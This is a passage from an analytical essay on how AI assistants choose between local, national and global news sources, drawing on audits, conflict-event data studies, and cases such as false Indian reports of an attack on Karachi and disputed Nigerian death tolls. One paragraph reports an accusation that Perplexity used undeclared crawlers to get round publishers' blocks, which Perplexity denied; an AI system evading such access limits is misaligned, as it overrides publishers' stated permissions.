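Only Fischer and colleagues separated local outlets from the rest, and they tested Google News in 2020. The audits of AI models count countries, brands or websites, as do Bridgman and Owen in their test of Canadian journalism. None of them measured how often an assistant cites an outlet from the area where the event happened. The share of citations that go to domestic outlets doesn't measure this either, because a newspaper in the capital may be farther from the event than a foreign station just over the border.

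A low domestic share isn't evidence of error, either. One of the events Kerche and colleagues list under Mexico was a weekend of festivities in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois, for which a Mexican newspaper would be an odd source. Another question was who had campaigned for the release of an American veteran held in Venezuela, according to the veteran's family. Five of the first six sources Grok cited were American and the sixth was Indian. American reporters were probably best placed to know what the family had said.

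In other cases, a low share of local outlets should worry people. If someone in Peru asks in Spanish about a landslide there and gets mostly foreign outlets, the assistant may well have missed reporters closer to the event. Its answer could still be correct, since the foreign outlets may have used Peruvian stringers.

### Why small outlets are missing

An outlet can be missing from an answer because the search engine ranked it too low, because it published little or nothing on the subject, because the search was in another language, or because the AI company had no access to its pages. The remedy depends on the cause, and the audits provide some evidence on each.

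The best evidence on ranking comes from comparing search engines that have the same web to search. In Peru, the share of domestic news that Google showed local users differed from the other search engines' share by more than 20 percentage points. All of them could find the same Peruvian newspapers, so a shortage of newspapers can't explain the gap. AI assistants inherit some of the search engines' ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that websites appearing in both an AI answer and the ordinary results for the same query ranked first in the ordinary results more often than in any other position.

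Simple faults can also contribute. Google admitted that its "Local News" box was showing non-local sources to a small number of users and said it was working on a fix, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Top stories looks broken*.

#### Too few local pages

In Latin America, the domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own address ending, such as .br for Brazil. It averaged more than half only in Brazil and Argentina. A search engine can't return reports that nobody has put online, which is a serious limitation for places where people get their local news from the radio.

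Even in a rich country, most articles come from a few publishers. *A geolocated dataset of German news articles* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for the number of articles across 3,211 German news sites. A search engine that ignored reputation and picked German articles at random would therefore still return mostly articles from large outlets. Magnusson made the same point about CNN, which can appear in more searches because it has the staff to cover more topics.

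People in places without local media may also read more national news because little else is available. *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* found some sign of this, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of three models.

A lack of local reporting doesn't explain the Manchester case, because the local paper published quickly and had more people on the story than many newspapers employ. Better ranking would have helped the paper. The village's radio station has only one short web page, so it might need someone to pay for a better website before better ranking could help.

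#### Language

In Kerche and colleagues' study, the diaspora user and the foreigner are both in the United States and differ only in the language of their question, so comparing them partially tests the effect of language. For events across all nine countries, Claude's effective number of outlets was 91 when the question was in the local language and 48 when it was in English. GPT-4o mini's also roughly halved in English, from 30 to 14, and so did Grok's. Perplexity's rose from 44 to 118. For the other three models, answers about different countries drew on a more similar set of outlets when the question was in English.

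Asking in the local language doesn't guarantee local sources. Yang describes an audit of Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, in which researchers asked the same questions in several languages. Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States whichever language they used.

Kerche and colleagues used French as the "local language" for Haiti, although most Haitians mainly speak Haitian Creole. Their "local" user would probably have had as much trouble finding a report published only in Creole as someone searching in English has finding the radio station's page.

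#### Blocking and licences

The BBC's results come close to a natural experiment on access. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from using its content. A publisher could block Gemini from using its articles and still appear in Google's search results, but at the time it couldn't keep them out of Google's AI summaries without harming its position in search. The BBC was absent from Gemini but appeared in more than half of the AI summaries. Google ran both products, and the BBC's fame and journalism were the same in both cases, so access is by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

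Perplexity cited the BBC often even though the BBC blocked its crawler. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round such blocks. Perplexity said that it respects blocks and that it had updated its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they would too.

The effect of licences is harder to isolate. *The Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI and was ChatGPT's most-cited source, but it was also the most-cited source on Gemini, and a deal with OpenAI can't explain that. It might have come first on ChatGPT even without a licence, because it publishes a great deal, its website is free to read, and some of its large competitors block AI crawlers.

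IPPR warns that if licensed outlets do appear more prominently, smaller and local ones could be shut out because they are less likely to get deals. A licence can also increase the share of an assistant's links that go to domestic media without helping local outlets. McNamara (2026) reports in *Does AI have a place in the newsroom?* that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to license the journalism of Nine, one of Australia's biggest media companies, for use in Copilot. If someone repeated Koskie's audit today, Copilot might link to Australian media more often, but the new links could all go to Nine, which was already among the few companies it cited.

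### Getting data from the companies

Outsiders can see which sources an assistant cites but often can't see which pages it retrieved and rejected, so it is hard for them to tell whether a small outlet was missing from the search results or the model chose not to cite it. The company that runs the assistant could find out from its own logs.

European law may give some researchers access to data on these systems. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine in August 2026. According to Kerche and colleagues, OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks in how ChatGPT retrieves and selects sources. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study "systemic" risks, including risks to media pluralism.

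With the right logs, such a researcher could follow one regional event through every step. If the local paper's article never appeared in the search results, the researcher could check the query's language, the ranking and whether the paper blocks crawlers. If the article appeared but ChatGPT cited a global outlet instead, OpenAI would have to look at how its model chooses sources. The right to data covers risks within the EU, though, so it would be easier to use for a flood in Slovenia than for an attack in the Amazon.

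## Who reports regional events more accurately?

Judging whether a global outlet or the local paper got a story right requires comparing their reports with a separate record of what happened. Even a full set of logs could show only why an assistant cited one instead of the other. Most regional events leave no separate record, but wars and violent elections are the main exception. Armies log attacks, peacekeepers file reports and election monitors answer surveys, and political scientists have spent years comparing these records with the news. Their work is the best test available of how well journalists cover remote places. It probably overstates the errors in ordinary regional news, because battles are harder for journalists to reach than strikes or floods.

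An outlet makes an omission error when it fails to report an event, and an error of detail when it reports the event but gets the death toll, place or culprit wrong. The same outlet may do well on one and badly on the other. An agency that publishes only what its correspondent has confirmed will get fewer details wrong than a station that broadcasts every phone call, but it will miss more events. Miller and colleagues add a third type, inflation, which means recording events that never happened or counting one event several times.

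The kind of error that matters depends on the question. An assistant needs only one correct detail to answer "How many people died in the village?", but it needs a complete list to answer "How many villages have armed men attacked this year?" If villages are missing from the list, its answer could be far too low even if it has every death toll right.

Overcounting is a particular danger for software that reads the news. In 2014 FiveThirtyEight, an American data-journalism site, charted kidnappings in Nigeria after the abduction of schoolgirls from Chibok. It used GDELT, the automated database that Kerche and colleagues later drew on. The world's press wrote so much about Chibok that GDELT recorded hundreds of extra kidnappings, and FiveThirtyEight wrongly concluded that kidnapping was soaring. GDELT also put events in the middle of the country when it couldn't work out where in Nigeria they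 had happened, which made the area around the capital look unusually dangerous. FiveThirtyEight apologised. Today's assistants read far better than GDELT did, but an assistant would repeat the error if it took ten differently worded articles about one attack to be about several attacks.

### Tolls and places in Afghanistan

The best evidence on the accuracy of details comes from Afghanistan, where American and Coalition forces kept a database of violent incidents. *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compares this database with international news reports, which the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, had already turned into a list of events with dates, places and deaths. Matching the two lists for 2008 and 2009 produced 1,077 pairs, each made up of a military record and a news-based record of the same deadly clash between the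 Taliban and Coalition forces.

Weidmann explained in an article for Good Authority why the military's version is a reasonable benchmark. Soldiers recorded locations by GPS and had little reason to falsify them, and nobody compiled the database for publication. Death tolls are more sensitive, and soldiers might have recorded a dead civilian as an insurgent, but that would not change the total.

The news placed only about half of the events within 15 km of where the military had them. Near the village, an error of 15 km could easily put the attack in the wrong settlement. The casualty counts matched in about half of the cases. When they differed, the news count was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, with no sign of systematic exaggeration or understatement by journalists.

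That last result is more reassuring for researchers who add up deaths across many attacks than for readers who ask about one. Suppose four attacks each killed 12 people and the news reported tolls of 12, 12, 6 and 18. The total of 48 is correct, but the tolls for the third and fourth attacks are wrong. If the military's numbers were correct, an assistant that relied on international news for the toll of one of these clashes would have been wrong about half the time, though perhaps often by only one or two deaths.

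Location errors grew with distance from densely populated areas, which Weidmann attributes to there being fewer witnesses. News reports also located roadside bombs more accurately than shootings. People can inspect the damage after a bomb goes off, but a gun battle keeps them away. This supports part of the knowledge argument for local reporters, because it shows that accuracy depends on someone having been there to see.

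However, the comparison doesn't show that local outlets do better, because all the news in it was international. An Afghan radio station might have been off by 5 km or by 40 km in locating the same attacks.

Journalists may not have made all of the errors. A researcher had to turn each village name into coordinates, and might have picked another village with the same name or used the middle of the district instead. But Weidmann could match two records only if they looked like the same event, so the comparison may have left out the worst reports. The Coalition was also a party to all of these fights, and must sometimes have estimated the number of Taliban dead from a distance.

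### Events that never reach the news

To measure omissions, researchers have to start from records made on the ground and look for events missing from the news, because pairs of records can't reveal an event that no journalist reported.

Shaver (2022), in *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, compared several news-based databases with official records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. An event's chance of getting into the databases depended on how intense the violence was, what weapons the attackers used, and who the attackers and their targets were. The databases also under-reported nonlethal violence.

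Such gaps can mislead even someone who reads everything. Shaver and co-authors repeated published studies in economics and political science, replacing the official records with news-based data. Most of the original findings disappeared. An assistant that relies on press reports to answer a question such as "does this kind of aid reduce attacks?" could go wrong in the same way, even if every article it cites is accurate.

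News coverage also fades over time. Shaver's *Research Portfolio* summarises another study, of tens of millions of recent news articles, which found that many major international issues get very little coverage and that reporting sometimes effectively stops while a crisis continues. If the attacks near the village go on for a year, reports of the later ones may be much harder to find than reports of the first.

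#### Elections in Malawi and Zambia

Governments are often a party to the violence they record, so it is useful to compare their records with reports from independent observers. In *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data*, von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2019) surveyed domestic election monitors in Malawi and Zambia and compared their answers with two databases built mainly from media reports, including the widely used Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED). Their reported averages work out to the following numbers of constituencies with election violence.

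| | Monitors reported violence | ACLED recorded violence | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, before the election | 42 | 7 | 3 |
| Malawi, after the election | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Zambia, before the election | 80 | 26 | 17 |
| Zambia, after the election | 14 | 14 | 6 |

ACLED missed pre-election violence in 39 of the 42 Malawian constituencies where monitors reported it. A second database, which covers social conflict in Africa, did worse, recording violence in two of Malawi's 193 constituencies and one of Zambia's 156. Under-reporting was greatest in sparsely populated areas and in places where people did not expect trouble.

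The monitors may have missed events too. Before Zambia's election, they reported no violence in nine of the 26 constituencies where ACLED recorded it. The monitors may never have heard about some of these events, and ACLED may have put others in the wrong constituency.

The overlap calculation used earlier for unreported attacks gives a rough estimate of how many constituencies with violence both sources missed. ACLED caught 17 of the monitors' 80, or 21%. If its 26 constituencies are also 21% of the true total, that total is about 122. The two lists together contain 89, so both missed about 33. The true total would be higher if both sources tended to notice the same well-known trouble spots, and lower if either recorded violence that didn't happen.

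Omissions like these can create false patterns. In one of von Borzyskowski and Wahman's analyses, ACLED's data showed more election violence in more urban constituencies, while the monitors' data showed no clear link. An assistant asked whether election violence in these countries was mainly an urban problem could easily have cited good sources and wrongly said yes.

*Seeing what Citizens Miss* (2026) argues that monitors improve reporting of election violence compared with crowdsourcing, in which ordinary citizens send in what they see. Both groups are local, so if this is right, the monitors' advantage must come from something other than living nearby, such as training or a duty to report. A radio station that pays a reporter to check its callers' stories is more like the monitors than the crowd.

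#### Events in which nobody died

Most research on omissions has counted deaths, but Croicu and Eck, in *Reporting of Non-Fatal Conflict Events*, studied how well the news covers events such as troop movements and attacks without casualties. They used records from the joint United Nations and African Union peacekeeping mission in Darfur, a region that the wire agencies' Sudanese correspondents covered from Khartoum.

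Öberg (2025) summarizes their findings in *Measurement Sophistry*. The news seriously under-reported events in which nobody died, and the less coercive an event was, the less likely it was to appear. For troop movements, the peacekeepers' records and ACLED had no events in common. Different definitions of a troop movement may partly explain this, but someone relying on the news would almost certainly have missed most of them. These movements matter greatly to residents, because the arrival of soldiers or militiamen may be their only warning before an attack.

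The peacekeepers' own records were flawed. A former official of the mission accused it of covering up attacks by the Sudanese government. According to de Waal (2014), the UN investigated 16 incidents and published a summary that did not support the charge but found "a tendency to under-report". The mission's early data also included some first reports whose figures later investigators found exaggerated. Such records, which researchers call "ground truth", come from people who were frightened, busy or under political pressure.

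#### Do local sources cover the countryside better?

None of these comparisons separates local outlets from others, because the databases combine many kinds of source. ACLED has checked one part of the question with its own African data, by calculating what share of the events from each kind of publication took place outside towns of 100,000 people or more. The share was 62% for local publications, 58% for national ones and 56% for those from outside Africa.

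The difference is in the expected direction but small. ACLED suggests that international media may take information from national publications, and national publications from local ones. If so, local media were the first to report some of the rural events in the international press. The check also used only events with an exact location, which must have excluded many of the remote events for which local reporters are most needed.

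### What reporters know and don't publish

Reporters often know about events that never appear in print, so not every omission is due to reporters staying in the capital. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, interviewed journalists who had covered political violence for major outlets. One said that the deaths of ten Iraqis would not have been worth a story in *The New York Times*. Another said that attacks on security forces in Burkina Faso no longer made international headlines because they happened too often. A third, who had covered Colombia, said that international outlets gave much more attention to atrocities by guerrillas than to those by paramilitaries or the government.

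To find out how much editors leave out, Shaver and colleagues hired seven freelance journalists in five countries and asked them to log every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not anyone would publish it. They then looked for each incident in ACLED.

| Country | Journalists | Incidents they reported | Share missing from ACLED | ACLED's own count for the period |
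|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 2 | 184 | 61–76% | 587 |
| Peru | 1 | 34 | 56–62% | 169 |
| Zimbabwe | 2 | 31 | 62–69% | 24 |
| South Africa | 1 | 19 | 37–53% | 194 |
| Mozambique | 1 | 18 | 22–50% | About 30 |

The shares are ranges because it isn't always clear whether two records describe the same incident. In Pakistan, many of the missing incidents were armed attacks in Balochistan, a remote province where the army restricts the press. In one month, the two journalists there reported between 59 and 83 deaths that ACLED didn't have. Adding them would raise ACLED's total for the country by a third to a half.

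The table also shows that one or two people can find only a small share of events. Only about 44 to 71 of the Pakistani journalists' incidents matched any of the 587 in ACLED, so the journalists missed roughly nine in ten of the incidents ACLED had found. An assistant would gain a good deal by adding two excellent local reporters to the international press, but would lose far more events than it gained if it relied on them instead.

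All seven freelancers had written for major international outlets, so some of those outlets' omissions in these countries evidently happened after a reporter had learned of the event. A local outlet has a different audience and might have run the story. An assistant that searches only prominent outlets won't find it, however many of their articles it reads.

#### Twice as many attacks

The same team also searched for attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories between 2000 and early 2023, excluding military operations. Three existing databases together contained 4,516 attacks. Shaver and colleagues found 4,191 more by adding reports from a Hebrew news site, organisations sympathetic to each side and Israeli government bodies.

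The databases recorded 72% of the known fatal attacks but only 50% of the nonfatal ones. They included nearly all the shootings and almost none of the stone-throwing. They covered attacks inside Israel better than attacks in the occupied West Bank, and attacks by Palestinians better than attacks by Israelis. A reader who relied on them would have got a distorted idea of who was attacking whom, even if every entry was correct.

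The researchers call these "local sources", but the Hebrew site belongs to *Yedioth Ahronoth*, one of Israel's biggest newspapers, and some of the organisations are in the United States. The result is good evidence for searching in the region's languages and looking beyond newspapers, but weaker evidence for relying on local outlets.

Extra sources don't always add this much. ACLED added three sources for Haiti at the start of 2025 and tells users to expect about 5% more events as a result.

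News agencies cover some events only with photographs or video. Over one month, Shaver and colleagues looked at how the Associated Press (AP) planned to cover 65 protests and similar events. For 25 of them, the AP planned photographs or video but no written story. An assistant that searches for text would probably miss most of those 25, just as it would miss the village radio station's broadcasts. In the agencies' archives, though, events covered only by photographers or camera crews made up just 1% to 4% of the total in the countries examined.

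A longer list of events is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers had no independent record to check the freelancers' incidents against. They discarded many reports from campaigning organisations because the reports described only an exchange of insults or gave too little information. They also warn that governments and such organisations have political reasons to exaggerate some kinds of violence and play down others.

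### Two databases and their sources

UCDP and ACLED disagree bitterly about whether local sources give a more accurate picture or just record more events. UCDP covers three kinds of deadly organised violence and includes a conflict only if it kills at least 25 people in a year. ACLED covers political violence and protest much more broadly, including events in which nobody dies.

In 2023 Clionadh Raleigh, who created ACLED, and her co-authors Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke argued that databases built on international and English-language media omit entire conflicts. In their own data, 69% of the events in Somalia came from a single local network. Reports from one local source accounted for 52% of events in Guatemala, 44% in Thailand and 43% in Benin. They don't think a single source is necessarily weak. Local networks exist to collect information that the media don't publish, so other sources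 wouldn't be expected to have it, and a story that many outlets repeat may still be false.

That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves nothing to check the network against. A list of 1,000 Somali events would include 690 from the network. If 5% of those are false, the list contains about 35 events that never happened, and if 30% are false, about 207. The list would look the same in both cases, and more complete than its rivals.

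Öberg, who directs UCDP, mainly objects that Raleigh and her co-authors misdescribed his database and wrongly assumed that it is meant to measure the same broad range of political violence as ACLED. He adds that they had nothing close to ground truth and used ACLED as the standard. By that standard, any event that only ACLED records will look like an omission by the other databases, even if ACLED is wrong. In Öberg's view, such a comparison can still show how definitions and sources change the results, but not which database is more accurate.

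Öberg also denies that UCDP neglects local sources. It finds events in more than 1,000 sources a year. Since 2018, 22 sources have ranked among its ten most used in at least one year. They include eight organisations that monitor conflicts, six national news organisations, four international ones, two services that collect local news and only one local newspaper, *El Sol de Tijuana* in Mexico. He says that local and national media make up a larger share of the 50 most used. By the definitions used for the village, most of UCDP's leading news sources still look domestic or prominent.

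Öberg's account of how news travels is more useful than the dispute over lists of sources. The closer reporters are to events, the smaller the events they cover and the more detail they give. Their audience is also more likely to favour one side, and outlets that cater to that audience are more likely to slant the story. National and international outlets then pick up the story if they think their own customers will care. If Öberg is right, the village's station is the most likely to have reported the attack and named the hamlets, but also the most likely to have taken a side on who was to blame.

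#### A count of the dead in Mexico

One example in the dispute shows why "more accurate" needs a definition. Raleigh and her co-authors wrote that ACLED recorded 6,739 civilians killed in Mexico in 2021, while UCDP recorded 28. From these figures, UCDP appears to have missed nearly all the deaths.

Öberg replies that the 28 come from only one of UCDP's three categories, the deliberate killing of unarmed civilians. In total, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year, while ACLED recorded about 8,300. UCDP identified 110 of its dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and classed the rest as unknown because its sources lacked that information.

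UCDP thus recorded more than twice as many deaths, while ACLED gave much more information about who the dead were. ACLED may have had better information on the victims, or it may have classified people whom UCDP would have left as unknown. Nobody in the argument had an independent record that could show which was true. An assistant asked how many civilians died in Mexico's gang violence in 2021 could answer 28, 110 or 6,739 and cite a respectable source for each. An honest answer would explain that, for most of the dead, UCDP couldn't tell whether they were civilians.

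Other gaps come from differences in definitions. For the Philippines in 2020, ACLED counted about 1,500 deaths and UCDP counted 374. Much of the difference came from killings in the government's war on drugs, which UCDP's definitions exclude. That doesn't make either number wrong, but an assistant that quotes one without saying what it covers will mislead people.

In *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (*Research & Politics*, July 2025), Öberg and Yilmaz re-examined the disputed cases. They conclude that most of the differences come from minor coding rules, different standards for judging sources, and errors in how Raleigh and her co-authors described UCDP's data, and that neither sources nor thresholds such as the 25-death minimum are the main reason.

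Each side runs one of the databases, so neither is a neutral judge. Öberg is right that comparing the databases can't show which is more accurate. But the studies that had records from the ground support Raleigh's broader claim that the news leaves out a great deal, especially in remote places and when nobody dies. They also show that ACLED misses a lot, even though it uses local sources. None of them measured how often the local sources were right about the events they did report.

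### Asking the people in the story

Away from war zones, researchers have checked newspapers' accuracy by asking the people quoted in published stories to identify errors. In a 2005 study of 14 American newspapers, Scott Maier found that these people reported errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Maier and two colleagues later extended the method to regional newspapers in Switzerland and Italy. The people quoted reported factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories, 52% of the Italian ones and 48% of the American ones.

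These error rates cast doubt on the idea that a local paper will be accurate because its reporters know the town. They include small mistakes such as a wrong job title, and Maier's 61% also includes complaints about emphasis and missing context, which the person quoted may judge no more reliably than the reporter. Even so, a factual error in half of all stories is a poor record for events that are much easier to cover than an attack on a village.

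This does not show that a distant national outlet is more accurate, because the newspapers were mostly covering their own areas and a national outlet would have ignored many of these stories. A fair comparison would need a local and a national outlet to report the same event, and the same people to check both reports.

The method also has a serious flaw for regional events, because only the people quoted in a story judge its accuracy. If researchers sent the agency's report on the village to everyone it quoted, only the government would receive it. The government would confirm that 12 people died, and the agency would get a perfect score. The station's callers might object to how it used their words, which would make the station look less accurate. Researchers would not ask the villagers whom neither outlet quoted.

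### From better sources to better answers

None of these comparisons tested an AI assistant, so they don't show whether its answers become more accurate when it uses local sources. The evidence on omissions suggests that local sources would help it learn of events, particularly those that were small, remote or not deadly. The Afghan results are a reason for it to be cautious about any exact toll or location from the international press, but they don't show whose number it should use instead.

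More local reporting in the search results might also fail to improve the assistant's answer. The assistant might mistranslate the station's page, or confuse the name of the market settlement with that of the district. It might find a local report of 60 deaths but leave that figure out after seeing that the agency reported 12.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could collect 200 regional events whose main facts a court, an inquiry or a careful count later established. They would ask an assistant the same questions about each event with different sources available, for example only prominent outlets at first and then local ones as well. Anthropic already lets developers restrict Claude to a list of approved websites, so changing the sources would take little work. They would score separately whether the assistant knew about the event and whether it got the toll, the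 place and the culprit right. A sample of 200 events would be barely enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 60%.

Timing is the harder problem. Once an inquiry publishes its findings, they are widely available online, and the assistant could look up the answer. The researchers would need copies of what each outlet published on the first day, including the station's one short page, and the events would have to have happened after the model's training ended. Someone would therefore have to start saving local news pages before knowing which ones would matter.

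## Local sources that are pressured, partisan or fake

A test like that would also have to separate local outlets that can publish what they know from those that can't, and both from websites that only pretend to be local. Being close to events helps a reporter find out what happened, but it gives readers a reason to believe the report only if the reporter really is there and could have published something different. Even if a newspaper routinely prints the army's denials, a report in it that soldiers had killed civilians would be strong evidence, because its editors would have had good reason to leave that out.

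### Newspapers and the governments they work under

Baum and Zhukov (2015), in *Filtering revolution*, studied how newspapers around the world covered the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. They collected 213,406 articles mentioning Libya from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries. They used wire agencies and broadcasters to build a separate list of 1,510 events in the war. They estimated how the events of one day changed the chance that a newspaper would run a story about Libya the next day. The table compares days without a given kind of event to some of the worst days of the war.

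| What happened the day before | Newspapers in democracies | Newspapers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Three protests instead of none | No clear change | −45% |
| Rebels killed or wounded 18 civilians instead of none | No clear change | +131% |
| The government killed or wounded 130 civilians instead of none | +8% | No clear change |

Newspapers in non-democracies cut their coverage of Libya after protests and greatly increased it after rebels hurt civilians. Newspapers in democracies changed their coverage only after the government hurt civilians. Baum and Zhukov conclude that both groups were biased, though by these numbers the newspapers in democracies were far less biased.

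The paper gives a different explanation for each bias. Most newspapers in democracies need to attract readers, and an uprising that might topple a dictator is a better story than a government that stays in power. In non-democracies, the state owns about 23% of newspapers, compared with 3.5% in democracies, and it can pressure the rest through licences, taxes and access to officials. Autocrats also have a reason to play down a revolt abroad, since people at home might copy it.

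Most of the countries that bombed Gaddafi's forces were democracies in NATO, so their newspapers might simply have been supporting their own side. Baum and Zhukov compared NATO members with other democracies and found little sign of this. Their measure is crude, though, because it records only whether a newspaper printed anything about Libya, so an article defending Gaddafi after a massacre counts the same as one condemning him. They also studied only one war.

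Nearly all these newspapers were foreign, but that did not make them neutral. Counting articles would not give an assistant a balanced picture either, because 86% of the articles came from democracies. Newspapers in non-democracies were also more alike in when they chose to cover Libya, so agreement among ten of them should count for less than agreement among ten newspapers that decide separately.

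### The attack on Karachi that never happened

In early May 2025, India launched military strikes in response to a terrorist attack that had killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Late on 8 May, Indian news channels falsely announced that the Indian Navy had attacked Karachi, a Pakistani port city. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that Zee News, Aaj Tak, Lokmat Hindi and News Nation had reported the port destroyed. India Today ran a segment on the navy's supposed first attack on Karachi since 1971. There were also false reports that India had captured Islamabad and that Pakistan's prime minister had surrendered.

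Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation into how the stories got on air. According to the *Post*, news anchors received unverified "leaks" from WhatsApp groups with ties to the government, and retired officers made the stories sound credible. An Indian security official told the newspaper anonymously that spreading misinformation had been a deliberate tactic. Several of the country's biggest channels were therefore repeating much the same rumours, and a viewer who checked one channel against another would have found apparent confirmation.

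Journalists in Karachi corrected the story within a day. *ARY News debunks Indian media reports of attack on Karachi Port* (Sadhwani, 2025) reports that the Pakistani channel broadcast live pictures of the port. According to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani site, the Karachi Port Trust posted at 8:09 a.m. on 9 May that the port was working normally. Journalists and residents in Pakistan who talked to BOOM also contradicted the Indian channels. By that evening, Lokmat Times had rated the claim false in *Did Indian Navy's INS Vikrant Attack Karachi Port?* (2025), although its sister channel had aired it.

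ARY News was not neutral, and its article accused the Indian media of "clownery". Pictures can also mislead. Aaj Tak had just shown 2023 footage of Israeli strikes on Gaza as if it were an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur. The port's own account was briefly unreliable too, when a post there reported heavy damage. The trust blamed hackers for the post. ARY's pictures were credible mainly because residents said the same thing and anyone in Karachi could go and look at the port.

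The prominent Indian channels were neither local nor domestic sources for an event in Karachi, but they did no better on an event in India. On 7 May, Pakistani shells killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a 47-year-old religious teacher in Poonch, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. He had gone out to buy groceries for his students. News18 MP Chhattisgarh and Republic World called him a top commander of a militant group, and Zee News called him a terrorist. The Poonch police said he had no such links, and residents protested. Some channels apologised. In June a local court ordered the police to open a case against News18 and Zee News.

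The national government did less to correct the big channels. Its fact-checking unit warned the public about video-game footage that people were passing off as the war, but Radio Free (2025) points out that the unit did not correct Aaj Tak for airing such footage. An assistant that treated the unit's silence as evidence that a broadcast was accurate would have been misled.

### Four counts of Christians killed in Nigeria

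In late 2025, Donald Trump threatened military action over the killing of Christians in Nigeria, and American newsrooms reported very different death tolls. CNN, the Associated Press and *The Washington Post* used ACLED's figures, while Fox News, the *New York Post* and *The Federalist* used those of Open Doors and Intersociety, according to SAN's *Nigerian Christian death data shows newsroom bias. Here’s how it works*. Open Doors is an international charity that studies the persecution of Christians, and Intersociety is a Nigerian human rights group. The Observatory of Religious Freedom in Africa (ORFA) published a fourth count with the International Institute for Religious Freedom (IIRF).

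The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to yearly rates.

| Group | Who it counted | Period | Deaths | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersociety | Christians | 1 January to 10 August 2025 | 7,087 | About 11,700 |
| ORFA | Christian civilians | October 2019 to September 2025 | 22,835 | About 3,800 |
| Open Doors | Christians | 12 months from October 2023 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
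| ACLED | People who died in attacks that specifically targeted Christians | January 2020 to September 2025 | 317 | About 55 |

**Intersociety.** The BBC's *Are Christians being persecuted in Nigeria as Trump claims?* checked the 70 media reports that Intersociety cited among its sources for 2025. The reports covered about 3,000 deaths in total, and some attacks seemed to appear more than once. About half of the reports didn't mention the victims' religion. Intersociety quoted Al Jazeera as saying 40 abducted farmers were "mainly Christians", which Al Jazeera had not said. Intersociety told the BBC that it also uses its knowledge of local populations, estimates of deaths in captivity and eyewitness accounts it can't publish. This evidence could be real, but nobody outside the group can check it. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, found no other source to corroborate Intersociety's figure of 7,087.

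ACLED's figure of 317 is much better documented than ORFA's, but it covers only deaths in violence that targeted Christians. ACLED itself warns that this is not the same as all violence against Christians. If armed men raid a village for its land and kill a Christian farmer, the death belongs in ORFA's count but not in the 317. ACLED has recorded about 21,000 civilian deaths for the same period, but Dubawa, a West African fact-checking site, notes that ACLED's data generally don't give the victims' religion. An outlet that reported 317 as the number of Christians killed in Nigeria would be wrong, probably by a factor of dozens.

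**ORFA** starts with ACLED's data, adds reports from local partners, and tries to establish each victim's religion on the ground (ORFA and IIRF, *Joint Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur*, 2026). The partners supplied about 39% of the attacks it recorded in 2025. Besides the Christians, it counted 10,519 Muslim civilians killed and 8,495 civilians whose religion it could not establish. This is the best attempt to count deaths by religion, which is what most people are asking about. But Dangwam's *Fulani militants killed four times more people than Boko Haram and ISWAP* reports that ORFA withholds its main partner's name for security reasons. The people involved may be in danger, but outsiders have to trust them without knowing who they are.

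ORFA and IIRF campaign for religious freedom, and a higher toll would help their case, so their criticism of Intersociety's totals is more convincing. They reject the totals because nobody can verify them incident by incident. Religion Watch's *Data wars over anti-Christian violence in Nigeria* reports similar criticism from a researcher named Petri. Dennis Petri directs IIRF, so an assistant should not count this as a second opinion.

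The groups also disagree about motives. ORFA and IIRF complain that officials and the media write "bandits" or "unknown gunmen" where villagers name militias from the Fulani, a mostly Muslim people, many of whom herd cattle. Analysts who spoke to the BBC attributed many of these attacks to crime or competition for land. A villager may well know who the attackers were without knowing whether they attacked over land or religion.

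### What each rule would have answered

The four proposals for choosing sources would have given an assistant quite different answers.

| Rule | Did India destroy Karachi's port? | Was the Poonch teacher a terrorist? | How many Christians do armed groups kill in Nigeria each year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust prominent outlets | Yes, if the outlets are Indian channels | Yes | From 55 to 11,700, depending on the outlet |
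| Trust local sources | No | No | 3,800 or 11,700, depending on the group |
| Judge each claim | No | No evidence that he was | Probably thousands, but the exact number is uncertain |
| Name the sources | Indian channels say yes, the port says no | Channels say yes, the police and his family say no | All four counts, with what each one covers |

Aaj Tak is one of India's largest Hindi news channels. A defender of prominent outlets could still say the assistant should have consulted a global wire agency about Karachi instead of Indian television. That may be good advice, but the assistant would have needed something other than audience size to know which famous outlets to avoid.

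The local rule worked for the port and the teacher because people nearby could see the port and knew the man. It would have been much less useful for determining who was behind the attack on the tourists. Indian officials blamed Pakistan and Pakistan denied it, so an assistant that deferred to the nearest newspaper might have given different answers on either side of the border. In Nigeria, the rule doesn't select a single count, and an assistant that preferred the group with the most obviously Nigerian name on its reports would have used the least verifiable one.

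Naming the sources works best for Nigeria, where much of the disagreement disappears once readers know what each group counted. It was also reasonable for Karachi late on 8 May, but by the following afternoon, still presenting two competing accounts would have been false balance.

### Websites that imitate local newspapers

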